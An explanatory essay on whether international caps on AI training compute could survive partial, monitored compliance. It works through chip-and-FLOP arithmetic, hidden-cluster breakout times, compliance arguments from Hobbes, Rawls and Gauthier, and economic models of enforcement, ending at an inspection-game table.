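# Do international AI agreements need full compliance, or can they tolerate partial, monitored compliance?

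## What a limit on AI training asks of its parties

An international limit on AI training would be an agreement between states that caps the computation a developer may use to train one AI model, or requires permission to exceed a set amount. Its purpose would be to prevent or delay systems that governments judge too dangerous to build. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several. A recurring doubt about all of them is whether they could survive some cheating.

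In the simplest case, two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will allow a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each declares its AI chips and admits the other's inspectors. A's intelligence service then reports that B may have ten thousand undeclared chips, or none. A must decide whether to sign before it can find out which is true.

Full compliance means that every party keeps every rule and each can be confident that the others do. If A insists on this, it should refuse the agreement, because it lacks that confidence. It could instead accept partial compliance, where some violations occur or go unseen and the parties still keep the agreement in force. Whether that would be prudent depends on what ten thousand chips can do and how quickly, how likely A is to find them first, what A would do once it had, and whether the agreement would survive the discovery.

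### Chips, runs and FLOP

Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. Inference is the later use of the finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. Both happen on AI chips, processors built for this kind of repetitive arithmetic, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants AI development halted. Most chips that run models can also train them, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research, so an inspector who has counted the chips in a data centre still does not know whether they are being used for training.

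One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP gives the size of a training run. FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip or a building. The formula that connects them is short:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that developers get in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s). If a developer runs 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation for 30 days, the total is

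100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and two more years at that pace would bring it to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. A's and B's cap would be a little below that. Published proposals vary widely, on both sides of that cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight and finds that four set a strict cap on total training compute, from 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement to 10²⁷ in the two most permissive.

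The formula also works backwards. Given a number of hidden chips, it yields the time they would need to reach a cap, here with the same speed and utilisation as above:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

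B's ten thousand chips, if they exist, would need about ten months to reach the agreed cap. Under a cap of 10²⁴ they would need three days. That may not be much worse for A, because if the cap is far below the danger level, a violator who crosses it still needs much more training to build something dangerous. But far more actors could break a low cap, and they could do it in far more buildings.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say only that the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, is sometimes a proxy for risk. They suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development itself, perhaps through international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They find that goal hard to discuss while the understanding of AI safety is so undeveloped, so they use training compute instead.

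A cap would require states to do more than hold back from large training runs. In Barnett's version of the regime, they would also gather all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, open these arrangements to foreign verification and restrict some research. Some of these terms would be hard to accept. For example, states may keep AI chips in military facilities, and a rival would want to know what was in those facilities.

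### Four things "partial compliance" can mean

Someone who claims that a training limit can live with partial compliance may have any of four situations in mind.

Some states may stay out. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a small number of holdouts, but that enough untracked hardware in those states could make tracking infeasible. So the number of holdouts matters less than how much hardware they have. A country without large data centres does the agreement little harm by staying out, at least until chips or researchers start moving there from elsewhere.

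Even if every state that matters has joined, some chips may be unaccounted for. A has this worry about B, and it is realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory, start from data compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, not evidence that one exists. A million chips at H100 speed could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. The researchers also conclude that outsiders cannot rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

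A third possibility is that some runs exceed the cap, whether by 10% or a hundredfold, even though monitors know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart describe a check against this called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, verifiers confirm samples of it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The check is weaker against distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over many sites, each too small to attract attention.

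Finally, a breach may be brief. B might switch off the cameras for a week, or start a forbidden run and stop when A protests. How much a week matters again depends on the number of chips. A hundred thousand H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, a quarter of the cap, and B could save the half-trained model and resume later. A completed run is worse because the trained model remains after the run ends. Barnett points out that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so anyone can copy them, and a state that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it.

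Tolerating one of these situations does not mean tolerating the others. A could reasonably sign even if a dozen countries without large data centres stay out, but refuse if B may be hiding ten thousand chips. It could overlook a single run 10% above the cap but treat a week without cameras as grounds for withdrawal, because it knows the size of the overshoot but not the size of any violation during that week. The shortfalls can also combine. Chips that vanish from B's inventory may reappear in a country that never joined, where A's inspectors have no right of entry.

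### Verification, enforcement and breakout time

Verification is the gathering of evidence that lets one party judge whether another is complying. Wasil and colleagues say it should be early, so that a violation is discovered before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and reliable, so that discovery is very likely. They note that writers on nuclear control were already discussing both conditions in 1946. Combined, the conditions give the quantity that matters for A, the detection probability, which is the chance that A discovers a given violation in time to respond.

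Enforcement is the response to a detected violation, which might be a demand to stop the run, sanctions, or A's own withdrawal. The literature on AI agreements is much thinner here. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and list the response as outside its scope. Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement strategies to future work. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to rely on partial compliance, because if the parties expect some violations, their agreement has to specify what happens after each one.

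Breakout time connects the two. It is the time a party would need, from the moment it starts to break the rules, to reach the capability that the agreement is meant to prevent. A is safe against a given violation if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous capability needs a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and that A has a 50% chance in each three-month period of finding a hidden cluster. If B has ten thousand hidden chips, the run takes ten months, A gets three full chances, and the probability that it finds the cluster before the run ends is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If B has a hundred thousand, the run takes 29 days and A may not get even one full chance. The difference would be smaller under real monitoring, since a larger cluster draws more power and is easier to see. Breakout time also includes assembling the chips and preparing the data, though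 B could shorten it by starting from a model that it trained before the agreement.

On these assumptions, A has a defensible reason to tolerate ten thousand hidden chips, provided it can respond in the time left after discovery, but no such reason to tolerate a hundred thousand.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

All of this holds only for the algorithms of a given year. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed cap in FLOP allows more capable models over time. If the computation required falls by a factor of g each year, a run at the cap after t years matches one gᵗ times as large at signing. With g = 3, a run at a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would after three years reach a capability that once took 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then. Breakout times shrink by the same factor,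 so B's ten months would become a little over three after one year.

Barnett argues that, as a result, monitored data centres could lawfully train dangerous models unless the parties lowered the cap, and clusters too small to monitor would gradually become able to train them. In the extreme case, one consumer graphics card would be enough, and limits on hardware could no longer control training. He therefore thinks that any restraint meant to last more than a few months would need some restrictions on AI research too. Developers can also raise a model's performance by letting it run for longer during inference, and a cap on training does not count that computation.

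The rate of this improvement is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of two- to sixfold a year. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold, and at sixtyfold B's ten months would shrink to five days within a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar training compute released at different times, which is closer to what matters under a cap. The yearly gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

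These rates also come from a period in which training runs were growing quickly, and a cap would end that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence, partly extrapolated, that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scale. If most progress is like this, a cap would slow the improvement of algorithms as well as the growth of runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which capability equals A × T (A for the quality of algorithms, T for training compute) only while T is larger than A. If compute stays fixed, capability stops rising at T². But the paper also suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because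 they were doing large runs, and that under a lasting limit they might look for ones that make better use of small runs.

Nobody has observed AI research under a binding cap, so the evidence doesn't show which of these is right. Either way, the parties would need a procedure for revising the cap. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer that exceeds the cap by 10% gains about as much as it would by waiting a month, while leaving the cap unchanged for three years allows a far larger gain.

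### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on training runs exists. The United States and China have agreed only to a dialogue on AI risks with a channel for reporting incidents, which Mint's *US-China AI hotline* describes, and to an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. On 20 November, President Trump announced that he and President Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing. Within the United States, six companies that signed a White House accord have accepted dates for hiring external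 auditors and setting internal controls, which CNA lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but none of those dates concerns the size of a training run.

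## When it is rational to keep an agreement: Hobbes, Gauthier and their critics

Suppose that states A and B sign the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Signing is rational for both because both prefer a mutual limit to a race. Each must then decide whether to comply. If B complies, A gains a lead by secretly exceeding the cap. If B cheats, A falls behind by complying. A does better by cheating in either case, and so does B. If both states reason this way, both will cheat and end up in the race they signed to avoid. Philosophers call this the compliance problem.

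| A's payoff, B's payoff | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | u″, u″ | 0, 1 |
| **A cheats** | 1, 0 | u′, u′ |

The scale runs from 0, the worst outcome for a state, to 1, the best. Mutual compliance is worth u″ to each state and mutual cheating is worth u′, with 1 > u″ > u′ > 0. Game theorists call any situation with this ordering a prisoner's dilemma.

A government would not see a training limit this way if it believed, as some people do, that a sufficiently dangerous AI system would harm its builder as much as anyone else. It would see nothing to gain from cheating, and its situation would be a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, rational players should have no trouble cooperating in a stag hunt if one of them moves first and the other can watch.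 The compliance problem arises for governments that think a larger training run would give them a strategic advantage.

### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes described the problem in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined people living without a common power over them, and gave the relations between sovereigns as a real example. He argued that if two such people make a contract that each will carry out later, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards, because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people also fear some coercive power.

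David Hume later told a similar story about two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today, and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Each could use the other's help, but the farmer who gets help today has no reason to return it tomorrow. His neighbour foresees this and stays at home, and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that taking turns does not remove the dilemma. If A opens its data centres to inspectors first, B can look inside and then keep its own closed.

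Hobbes's "Foole" is a sceptic who asks why he should not break a contract whenever breaking it benefits him. Hobbes's reply covers only contracts where one side has already performed or some power can force performance. He argues that breaking such a contract is unreasonable if the breaker has no good reason to expect to benefit, even if he happens to. He adds that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. Someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can stay in an alliance only if they misjudge him, and he cannot count on that.

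That argument depends on the allies' judgement. If they often mistake a cheat for an honest partner, it can be rational to break an agreement, as the Foole claims.

Hobbes's main remedy was a sovereign who punishes breaches. Haji (1989), in *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, raises two difficulties with it. People in Hobbes's state of nature seem to face the same dilemma when they try to set up the sovereign. If they succeed, they keep their contracts because cheating no longer benefits them, which doesn't answer the Foole's question of whether it is rational to keep a contract when cheating would benefit them. States have no sovereign above them, so a limit on AI training needs some other assurance that they will comply.

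### Strict and partial compliance in Rawls

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls divided the theory of justice into two parts according to how much compliance the theorist assumes. Strict compliance theory concerns which principles people should choose for a society in which nearly everyone will then act justly. Partial compliance theory concerns how to deal with injustice, and covers punishment, just war and civil disobedience. Rawls worked mostly on strict compliance because he thought partial compliance theory depended on it.

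Rawls uses "partial compliance" to name a branch of theory, whereas for a training limit the term describes how far the parties actually comply. His distinction between strict and partial compliance theory is still useful here, because a draft agreement that sets a cap and a system of inspections, but no response to a breach, covers only the half of the theory that assumes everyone will comply.

Rawls thought that enforcement would still be necessary under strict compliance. People who all intend to keep fair rules may still doubt one another, and public penalties remove that doubt even if the government never has to use them. Similarly, states A and B might both intend to keep the cap, yet each might abandon it out of fear that the other will.

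### Gauthier's condition

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer Hobbes's Foole without relying on a sovereign. Gauthier was a contractarian, meaning that he derived moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to. He proposed asking which kind of agent it is advantageous to be before asking what to do on a given occasion.

He compares two kinds of maximiser. A straightforward maximiser does whatever serves its own interests best at each choice. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with others it expects to keep them, even when it could gain by cheating, and otherwise acts as a straightforward maximiser. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, states more exactly that, in the two-party case, a constrained maximiser cooperates if and only if it expects more from doing so than from mutual non-cooperation, whether or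 not cheating would bring still more. If c is the chance that the other side complies, u″ the payoff from mutual cooperation and u′ the payoff from mutual non-cooperation, the condition is c × u″ > u′. With u″ = 2/3 and u′ = 1/3, A should comply once it is more than 50% confident that B will.

Gauthier did not require perfect compliance from the other side either. In a passage that Haji quotes, he asks only for a "nearly fair and optimal" outcome, because people often cannot expect others to do exactly what an agreement requires.

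If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, the choice between the two would be easy. Constrained maximisers would get u″ with one another and u′ with everyone else, while straightforward maximisers would always get u′. But nobody is that transparent. Gauthier therefore supposes that people are translucent, so that others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork but without certainty. Three probabilities then matter:

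- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and loses by it.

Start from u′, which is what each party gets whenever cooperation fails to begin. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r, they succeed in cooperating with probability p, and each then gains u″ − u′. It meets a cheat with probability 1 − r, the cheat fools it with probability q, and it then falls from u′ to 0. So its expected payoff is

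u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser gains over u′ only when it meets a constrained maximiser and fools it, which lifts it from u′ to 1. Its expected payoff is

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Compliance pays if the constrained maximiser's payoff is larger. Subtracting u′ from both sides, moving the loss across and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

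The ratio p/q measures how well compliers tell each other from cheats. The first term, (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′), compares the gain from exploiting a complier with the gain from cooperating. The second term compares the victim's loss with the gain from cooperating, weighted by the odds of meeting a cheat. It is zero when r = 1 and grows without limit as r approaches 0. The condition does not require r to be 1, so Gauthier claims only that compliance pays when compliers are a "significant proportion" of the population and can identify one another reasonably well.

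### The condition applied to a training limit

A faces one state rather than a population, so r becomes A's confidence, before any inspection, that B has adopted a policy of keeping the cap. The other two numbers depend on verification. For A, q is the chance that monitoring fails to catch a cheating B in time, which is 1 minus the detection probability, and p is the chance that two honest states both pass. False alarms lower p, for instance when a camera fails or B refuses entry to a military site for reasons unrelated to AI.

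The ratio that A needs depends heavily on the stakes. The payoffs below are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Confidence in B (r) | Moderate stakes: u″ = 2/3, u′ = 1/3 | Large prize for cheating: u″ = 0.3, u′ = 0.2 | Ruin for the victim: u″ = 0.95, u′ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 14 | 56 |

Suppose that p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, so that monitoring misses one cheat in five and the ratio is 4.5. At moderate stakes, any r above about 0.29 is enough, because A also takes the inspection result into account. If A starts at 29% and B then passes inspection, A's confidence rises to about 65%, above the 50% that it needs to comply.

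With a large prize for cheating, the same monitoring fails at every r. Even if A were certain of B's good faith, the ratio would have to exceed 8. With p still at 0.9 and r at 0.5, monitoring would have to miss fewer than 9% of cheats. A government might face these payoffs if it thought that whoever first builds a dominant AI system will dictate terms to everyone else, so that every outcome short of winning is worth little.

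In the right-hand column, by contrast, racing and mutual restraint are both tolerable, and the only terrible outcome is to hold back while the other side races. Monitoring with a ratio of 4.5 can support an agreement only if A begins with about 88% confidence in B.

So what A needs depends on what it fears. If the problem is the size of the prize, A needs monitoring that misses less, or some way to make the prize smaller. If the problem is ruin, A also needs a good reason to trust B before inspections begin, perhaps from years of smaller agreements. The condition leaves out the cost of these measures, though the economist James Buchanan made the cost of enforcement central to his theory of the social contract.

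### A state that is asked to accept second place

A party can be trustworthy and still turn down an agreement that would leave it better off. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) describes two attitudes that Gauthier distinguished. A broadly compliant party joins any scheme that leaves it better off than no cooperation would, while a narrowly compliant party joins only if its share is at least fair. Gauthier argued that narrow compliance is the rational attitude, because a party known to accept very small shares invites others to offer it nothing larger.

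Fairness depends on how far each side moves from its starting point towards its best possible deal. In 1986 Gauthier wanted to make the largest relative concession as small as possible. By 2013 he had dropped the idea of a bargain and wanted instead to make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains. For a simple training limit, both rules give the same answer. Suppose that a race would be worth 1/3 to each state and that neither could get more than 0.9 under any agreement. An agreement that freezes A's existing lead gives A 0.9 and B 0.4, so A gets all of its potential gain and B gets about 12%. Parity, worth 2/3 to each state, would give each about 59%.

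A narrowly compliant B refuses to freeze A's lead, even though B would get 0.4 from the agreement and only 1/3 without it. A has a reason to care about fairness even if B doesn't, because the worse the terms are for B, the more accurate the monitoring has to be. Even if B fully trusts A, Gauthier's condition requires the ratio p/q to exceed 10 before B does better by complying on these terms. With parity and the same trust, the ratio would only have to exceed 2.

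Second place can be fair on Gauthier's account, because the parties know their own strengths and bargain from them. For example, if a race would have left A with 0.5 and B with 0.2, an agreement worth 0.7 to A and 0.55 to B gives each exactly half of its potential gain, even though B is still behind.

The next dispute would be over the starting point. Gauthier does not let a party count an advantage it gained by making the other worse off than if the two had had no dealings. A's refusal to sell its own chips to B would probably pass this test, but its pressure on third countries to refuse B as well might not. Any real agreement that left China behind the United States would raise this dispute.

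Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a weakness in the case for narrow compliance, which Koons reconstructs as another prisoner's dilemma. Two narrow parties deter unfair offers and get 2 each, while two broad parties get 1 each. If only one is narrow, the broad party gets 3, because it benefits from the other's firmness and also takes the unfair deals, and the narrow party gets 0. Each therefore has a reason to leave the firmness to the other. To fix this, Koons has narrow compliers also refuse to cooperate with broad ones, with anyone who cooperates with broad ones, and so on without end.

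For a training limit, that repair would require B to boycott every small state that accepts A's terms, which is hard to imagine. But the problem is less serious if the agreement depends on only two states, because then no third party can give A what B is withholding, and B's refusal has its full effect. Koons also raises a difficulty that is harder to avoid, which is that there are many conceptions of fairness and a narrow complier could adopt any of them. If A thinks it fair to keep a lead that it earned and B thinks only parity is fair, they could never sign even though both are entirely trustworthy.

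### A rational policy and a costly act

Even if a state benefits from being the kind that keeps agreements, it may not benefit from keeping a particular one. Suppose B finds that it could carry out a forbidden training run without anyone ever knowing. It already has the benefits of its good character, so it is unclear why it should comply now.

Gauthier answers, in a passage Haji quotes, that "If one's dispositions to choose are rational, then surely one's choices are also rational." Haji replies that Gauthier asserts this without arguing for it. He also asks why it should be more rational to maximise once, when choosing a disposition, than at every choice afterwards. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, also asks how an act that fails to maximise could be rational just because it expresses a disposition that was worth acquiring.

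This is a serious problem for Gauthier's attempt to derive morality from self-interest. It is less serious for a training limit, for a reason Haji gives. He imagines two prisoners who each get 9 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess, while a lone confessor gets 10 and leaves his partner with 0. If the two can read each other's intentions, each knows that the other will match whatever he does. Silence is then the better choice even for a straightforward maximiser with no special disposition to cooperate. Capraro and Halpern (2016) formalise a similar idea in a model where a player who considers switching to defection believes that the other may notice the switch.

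Monitoring can put B in that position. Suppose that A complies, that it discovers a breach in time with probability d, and that both states then go back to racing. Cheating is worth du′ + (1 − d) to B and compliance is worth u″, so a purely self-interested B complies if

d > (1 − u″)/(1 − u′).

This is Gauthier's condition with r = 1, p = 1 and q = 1 − d. The threshold is 50% at moderate stakes and 87.5% with a large prize for cheating. A's chance of finding B's ten thousand hidden chips before they complete a run at the cap is also 87.5%, so in the large-prize case B would be indifferent between cheating and complying.

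B's character hardly matters above the threshold, but below it A would be relying on B to pass up a profitable breach that B would probably get away with. The objection applies fully in that case, and negotiators would be unwise to make a training limit depend on Gauthier's reply to it.

### Governments change

A disposition belongs to a particular government, and the one that signs an agreement may be gone in a few years. If each new government in B has a 90% chance of continuing the policy, the policy has a 73% chance of surviving three changes of government. At moderate stakes, with p/q at 4.5, A could accept that, since the chance falls below the required 0.29 only after the twelfth change. But in the case where the victim faces ruin, A's confidence would be too low after the second change.

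However, A does not have to judge B once and for all. A constrained maximiser cooperates conditionally, so A can reassess B after every election and stop complying if it no longer trusts B. This protects A only if it notices that B has changed before B can take advantage. That may be easier when B is a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than people, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

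That is more plausible for a new government that campaigned against the agreement than for an old one that authorises a covert project. Inspectors who work permanently inside B's data centres would help in both cases, because B would have to expel or deceive them first, and an expulsion, at least, is hard to hide.

### Two states are not a population

Gauthier's argument assumes that one agent chooses a disposition while everyone else's stays fixed. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) argues that it therefore applies only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, and not to parties who choose strategically. Mintoff finds an inconsistency in the same assumption. Gauthier's agents treat one another's choices as responsive when they decide whether to cooperate, but as fixed when they decide which disposition to adopt.

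With only two states, neither state's policy is fixed. B's policy depends on how much B trusts A, and A knows this. Suppose A is privately 60% confident that B will comply, which is ample at moderate stakes. If A learns that B is only 20% confident in A, A should expect B to cheat, and its own confidence should fall sharply. So r cannot be a private estimate. Each state needs evidence about the other that both can see, and each needs to know that the other has seen it.

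Goodwill on both sides would not be enough either. Mintoff points out that if two parties will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, it does not follow that either will, and both may wait forever. One solution, which he takes from Richmond Campbell, is to identify a constrained maximiser by its readiness to return cooperation when it moves second. States can demonstrate this readiness in small steps. State A opens one data centre to inspection, state B opens one in return, and neither risks much if the other stops. This also partly solves Hobbes's problem of the first performer, because the first performance can be small.

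### If the first defection is decisive

Many optimists about cooperation between rivals rely on repetition, since a state that cheats this year can expect punishment next year. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how cooperation can unravel if both sides know which round is the last. Both will cheat in that round, since no punishment can follow, so they have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start. In practice people cooperate until close to the end, and a small doubt about whether the other side reasons this way can be enough to sustain cooperation. An AI race could have a last round, though, in which one side builds a system that leaves the other unable to respond.

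Gauthier's condition applies to a single encounter in which the cheat gets 1 and the victim gets 0, with no second chance. The formula therefore already covers a decisive first defection, which makes the agreement harder to keep but not irrational. The ratio p/q has to be high if the prize is large, and r has to be high as well if the loss is ruinous. If A can reach neither, it should not sign.

The formula leaves out breaches that are not decisive. Suppose that at moderate stakes B exceeds the cap by a little, which gains B 0.04 and reduces A's payoff from about 0.67 to 0.63. A would get only about 0.33 if it withdrew in protest, so it should stay. The same reasoning applies for up to eight such breaches.

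B can also work out that A will not withdraw over 0.04, so it has an incentive to take 0.04 again. A broadly compliant A has no defence, because it accepts anything better than a race, and a narrowly compliant A may abandon a good agreement over a small loss. A needs a response that takes more than 0.04 from B and leaves the agreement in force, such as a temporary reduction in B's cap.

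## How much compliance is worth paying for

A temporary cut in B's cap deters the breach worth 0.04 only if A detects such breaches often enough. Let d be the chance that A detects one, and L what B then loses compared with having complied. B expects to lose by cheating if d × L is greater than (1 − d) × 0.04. If A detects half of these breaches, a penalty just above 0.04 is enough. If it detects a quarter, the penalty has to exceed 0.12, and if it detects a tenth, 0.36. At moderate stakes, B would lose only 0.33 if the whole agreement collapsed, so even the threat to withdraw would not deter this small breach if A detected only a tenth of them. A would have to pay for better monitoring or accept the breaches.

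Since the late 1960s, economists have studied how much compliance is worth paying for, mostly in cases of burglary, pollution and tax evasion. They concluded that a society should not try to prevent every violation, because preventing some would cost more than the harm they cause. Whether that holds for a limit on AI training depends on how much harm one more violation could cause.

### Crime as a cost to minimise

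The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), set the problem up as a sum of costs that a society should make as small as possible:

loss = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O.

O is the number of offences, and D is the damage they do, minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders with probability p. The last term is the cost of punishing them, where f is the severity of the punishment and b is the cost to society of each unit of severity, which is near zero for a fine and high for a prison sentence. More enforcement reduces offences and the damage they do, but usually increases the other terms. The cheapest policy stops where further enforcement would cost more than it saves, and some offences usually remain at that point. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, describes the result as an "optimal amount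 of crime".

George Stigler, in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), argued similarly that a society should aim for as much compliance as it thinks it can afford. He also warned against punishing small offences as heavily as large ones. If the penalty is the same for stealing five dollars as for stealing five thousand, a thief might as well steal five thousand. Garvie and Keeler (1994) list this argument, known as marginal deterrence, among the reasons why the maximum fine is not always best. The argument applies directly to a training limit. If A would leave the agreement over any overrun, B has nothing more to lose by going a hundredfold over the cap once it has gone 10% over.

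Mookherjee and Png (1994) conclude that a regulator who monitors every level of an activity at the same rate should legalise some range of very minor acts. A treaty could do this by stating a margin, for example no response to a training run below 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is safer than quietly overlooking small breaches, because both sides know where the tolerance ends.

*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) explains why the best policy usually leaves some offenders undeterred. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities detect 25% of cases, a fine of $4,000 makes the expected fine equal to the harm. A fine of $10,000 with 10% detection deters just as well and costs less to enforce, so the authorities should raise the fine to the most that offenders can pay. If the expected fine still equals the harm at that point, the people it only just deters would gain about $1,000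 from an act that does $1,000 of harm. Checking a little less would save money, and society would lose almost nothing if these people went ahead.

Two assumptions in that reasoning are doubtful when applied to states. First, it counts the offender's gain as a gain to society, but much of what B gains by secretly overtaking A is A's loss. Polinsky and Shavell accept that without this assumption, heavier sanctions and more enforcement would be justified. Second, it assumes a penalty that does little harm to whoever imposes it and is easy to increase. Trade sanctions are more like prison than a fine, since they also hurt the state that imposes them. If A can't increase the penalty much, it can't make up for weak monitoring with severe punishment.

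### Reluctance to punish

Becker assumes a government with authority over the offenders. States are closer to the people in Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), who make a contract and must also enforce it on one another. Buchanan pointed out that a rule worth having if enforcement were free may not be worth having once its members must pay for it. So the parties should choose the rule and the amount of enforcement together. For instance, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might be better than one of 10²⁶ if inspections were free, but worse once the parties include the cost of inspecting the extra buildings.

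Buchanan thought that most of the cost of enforcement was the unpleasantness of punishing people, rather than police or prisons. Punishment is meant to prevent violations, but it comes after the damage is done and can't undo it. Buchanan's chapter on the punishment dilemma gives an example with an enforcer, A, and an offender, B. Once B has broken the law, A's payoff is −2 for punishing B and −1 for letting it go, so A lets it go. B can foresee this and always offends.

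Now suppose A commits in advance to punishing offences, and this deters two-thirds of them. A gets 4 when B obeys and −2 when it punishes B, so its expected payoff is 2/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 2 = 2, compared with −1 if it never punishes. With Buchanan's numbers, the commitment is worth making if it deters more than one offence in six. But A still prefers to back down every time an offence occurs. Buchanan's solution was to give an outside agent irrevocable instructions before anyone has broken the law.

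No outside agent has power over both State A and State B, but they can write the response to a violation into the treaty. For example, the violator's cap could be cut automatically unless both parties vote to stop it. A government would find this easier to carry out than sanctions that it has to propose, justify and pay for during a crisis, but it would still have to prevent the violator from ignoring the cut.

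In his last chapter, *Beyond Pragmatism*, Buchanan describes citizens who demand law and order but object to the punishments it requires. Their government responds by hiring more police and leaving punishments as they are. Something similar could happen with a training limit, because governments may find it easier to agree on inspectors and sensors than on what to do with the findings. Research on AI agreements already tends to focus more on monitoring than on how to respond to violations.

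Buchanan also compared law to a capital asset. Someone who owns 100 units of capital that yield 10 a year can enjoy 20 this year by consuming 10 units of the capital, but will get only 9 a year afterward. He thought law was more fragile than ordinary capital because its benefits grow with age, so people who destroy an old legal order may never live to see its replacement yield as much. This argument is a reason not to tolerate violations, since each one uses up confidence that took years to build, but also a reason not to leave a flawed agreement over a minor breach. Buchanan gave the example of an owner who dislikes an old building but is better off keeping it because it could be sold only for scrap.

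### The inspection game

Game theorists have modelled the contest between inspectors and inspected states since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first studies (Avenhaus 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). In a simple version, A decides each month whether to inspect one of B's data centres, and B decides at the same time whether to cheat there. An inspection costs A an amount k and always catches a violation in time to prevent the harm H. B gains G from a violation that A misses and loses L from one that A catches.

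| A's payoff, B's payoff | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A inspects** | −k, 0 | −k, −L |
| **A does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −H, G |

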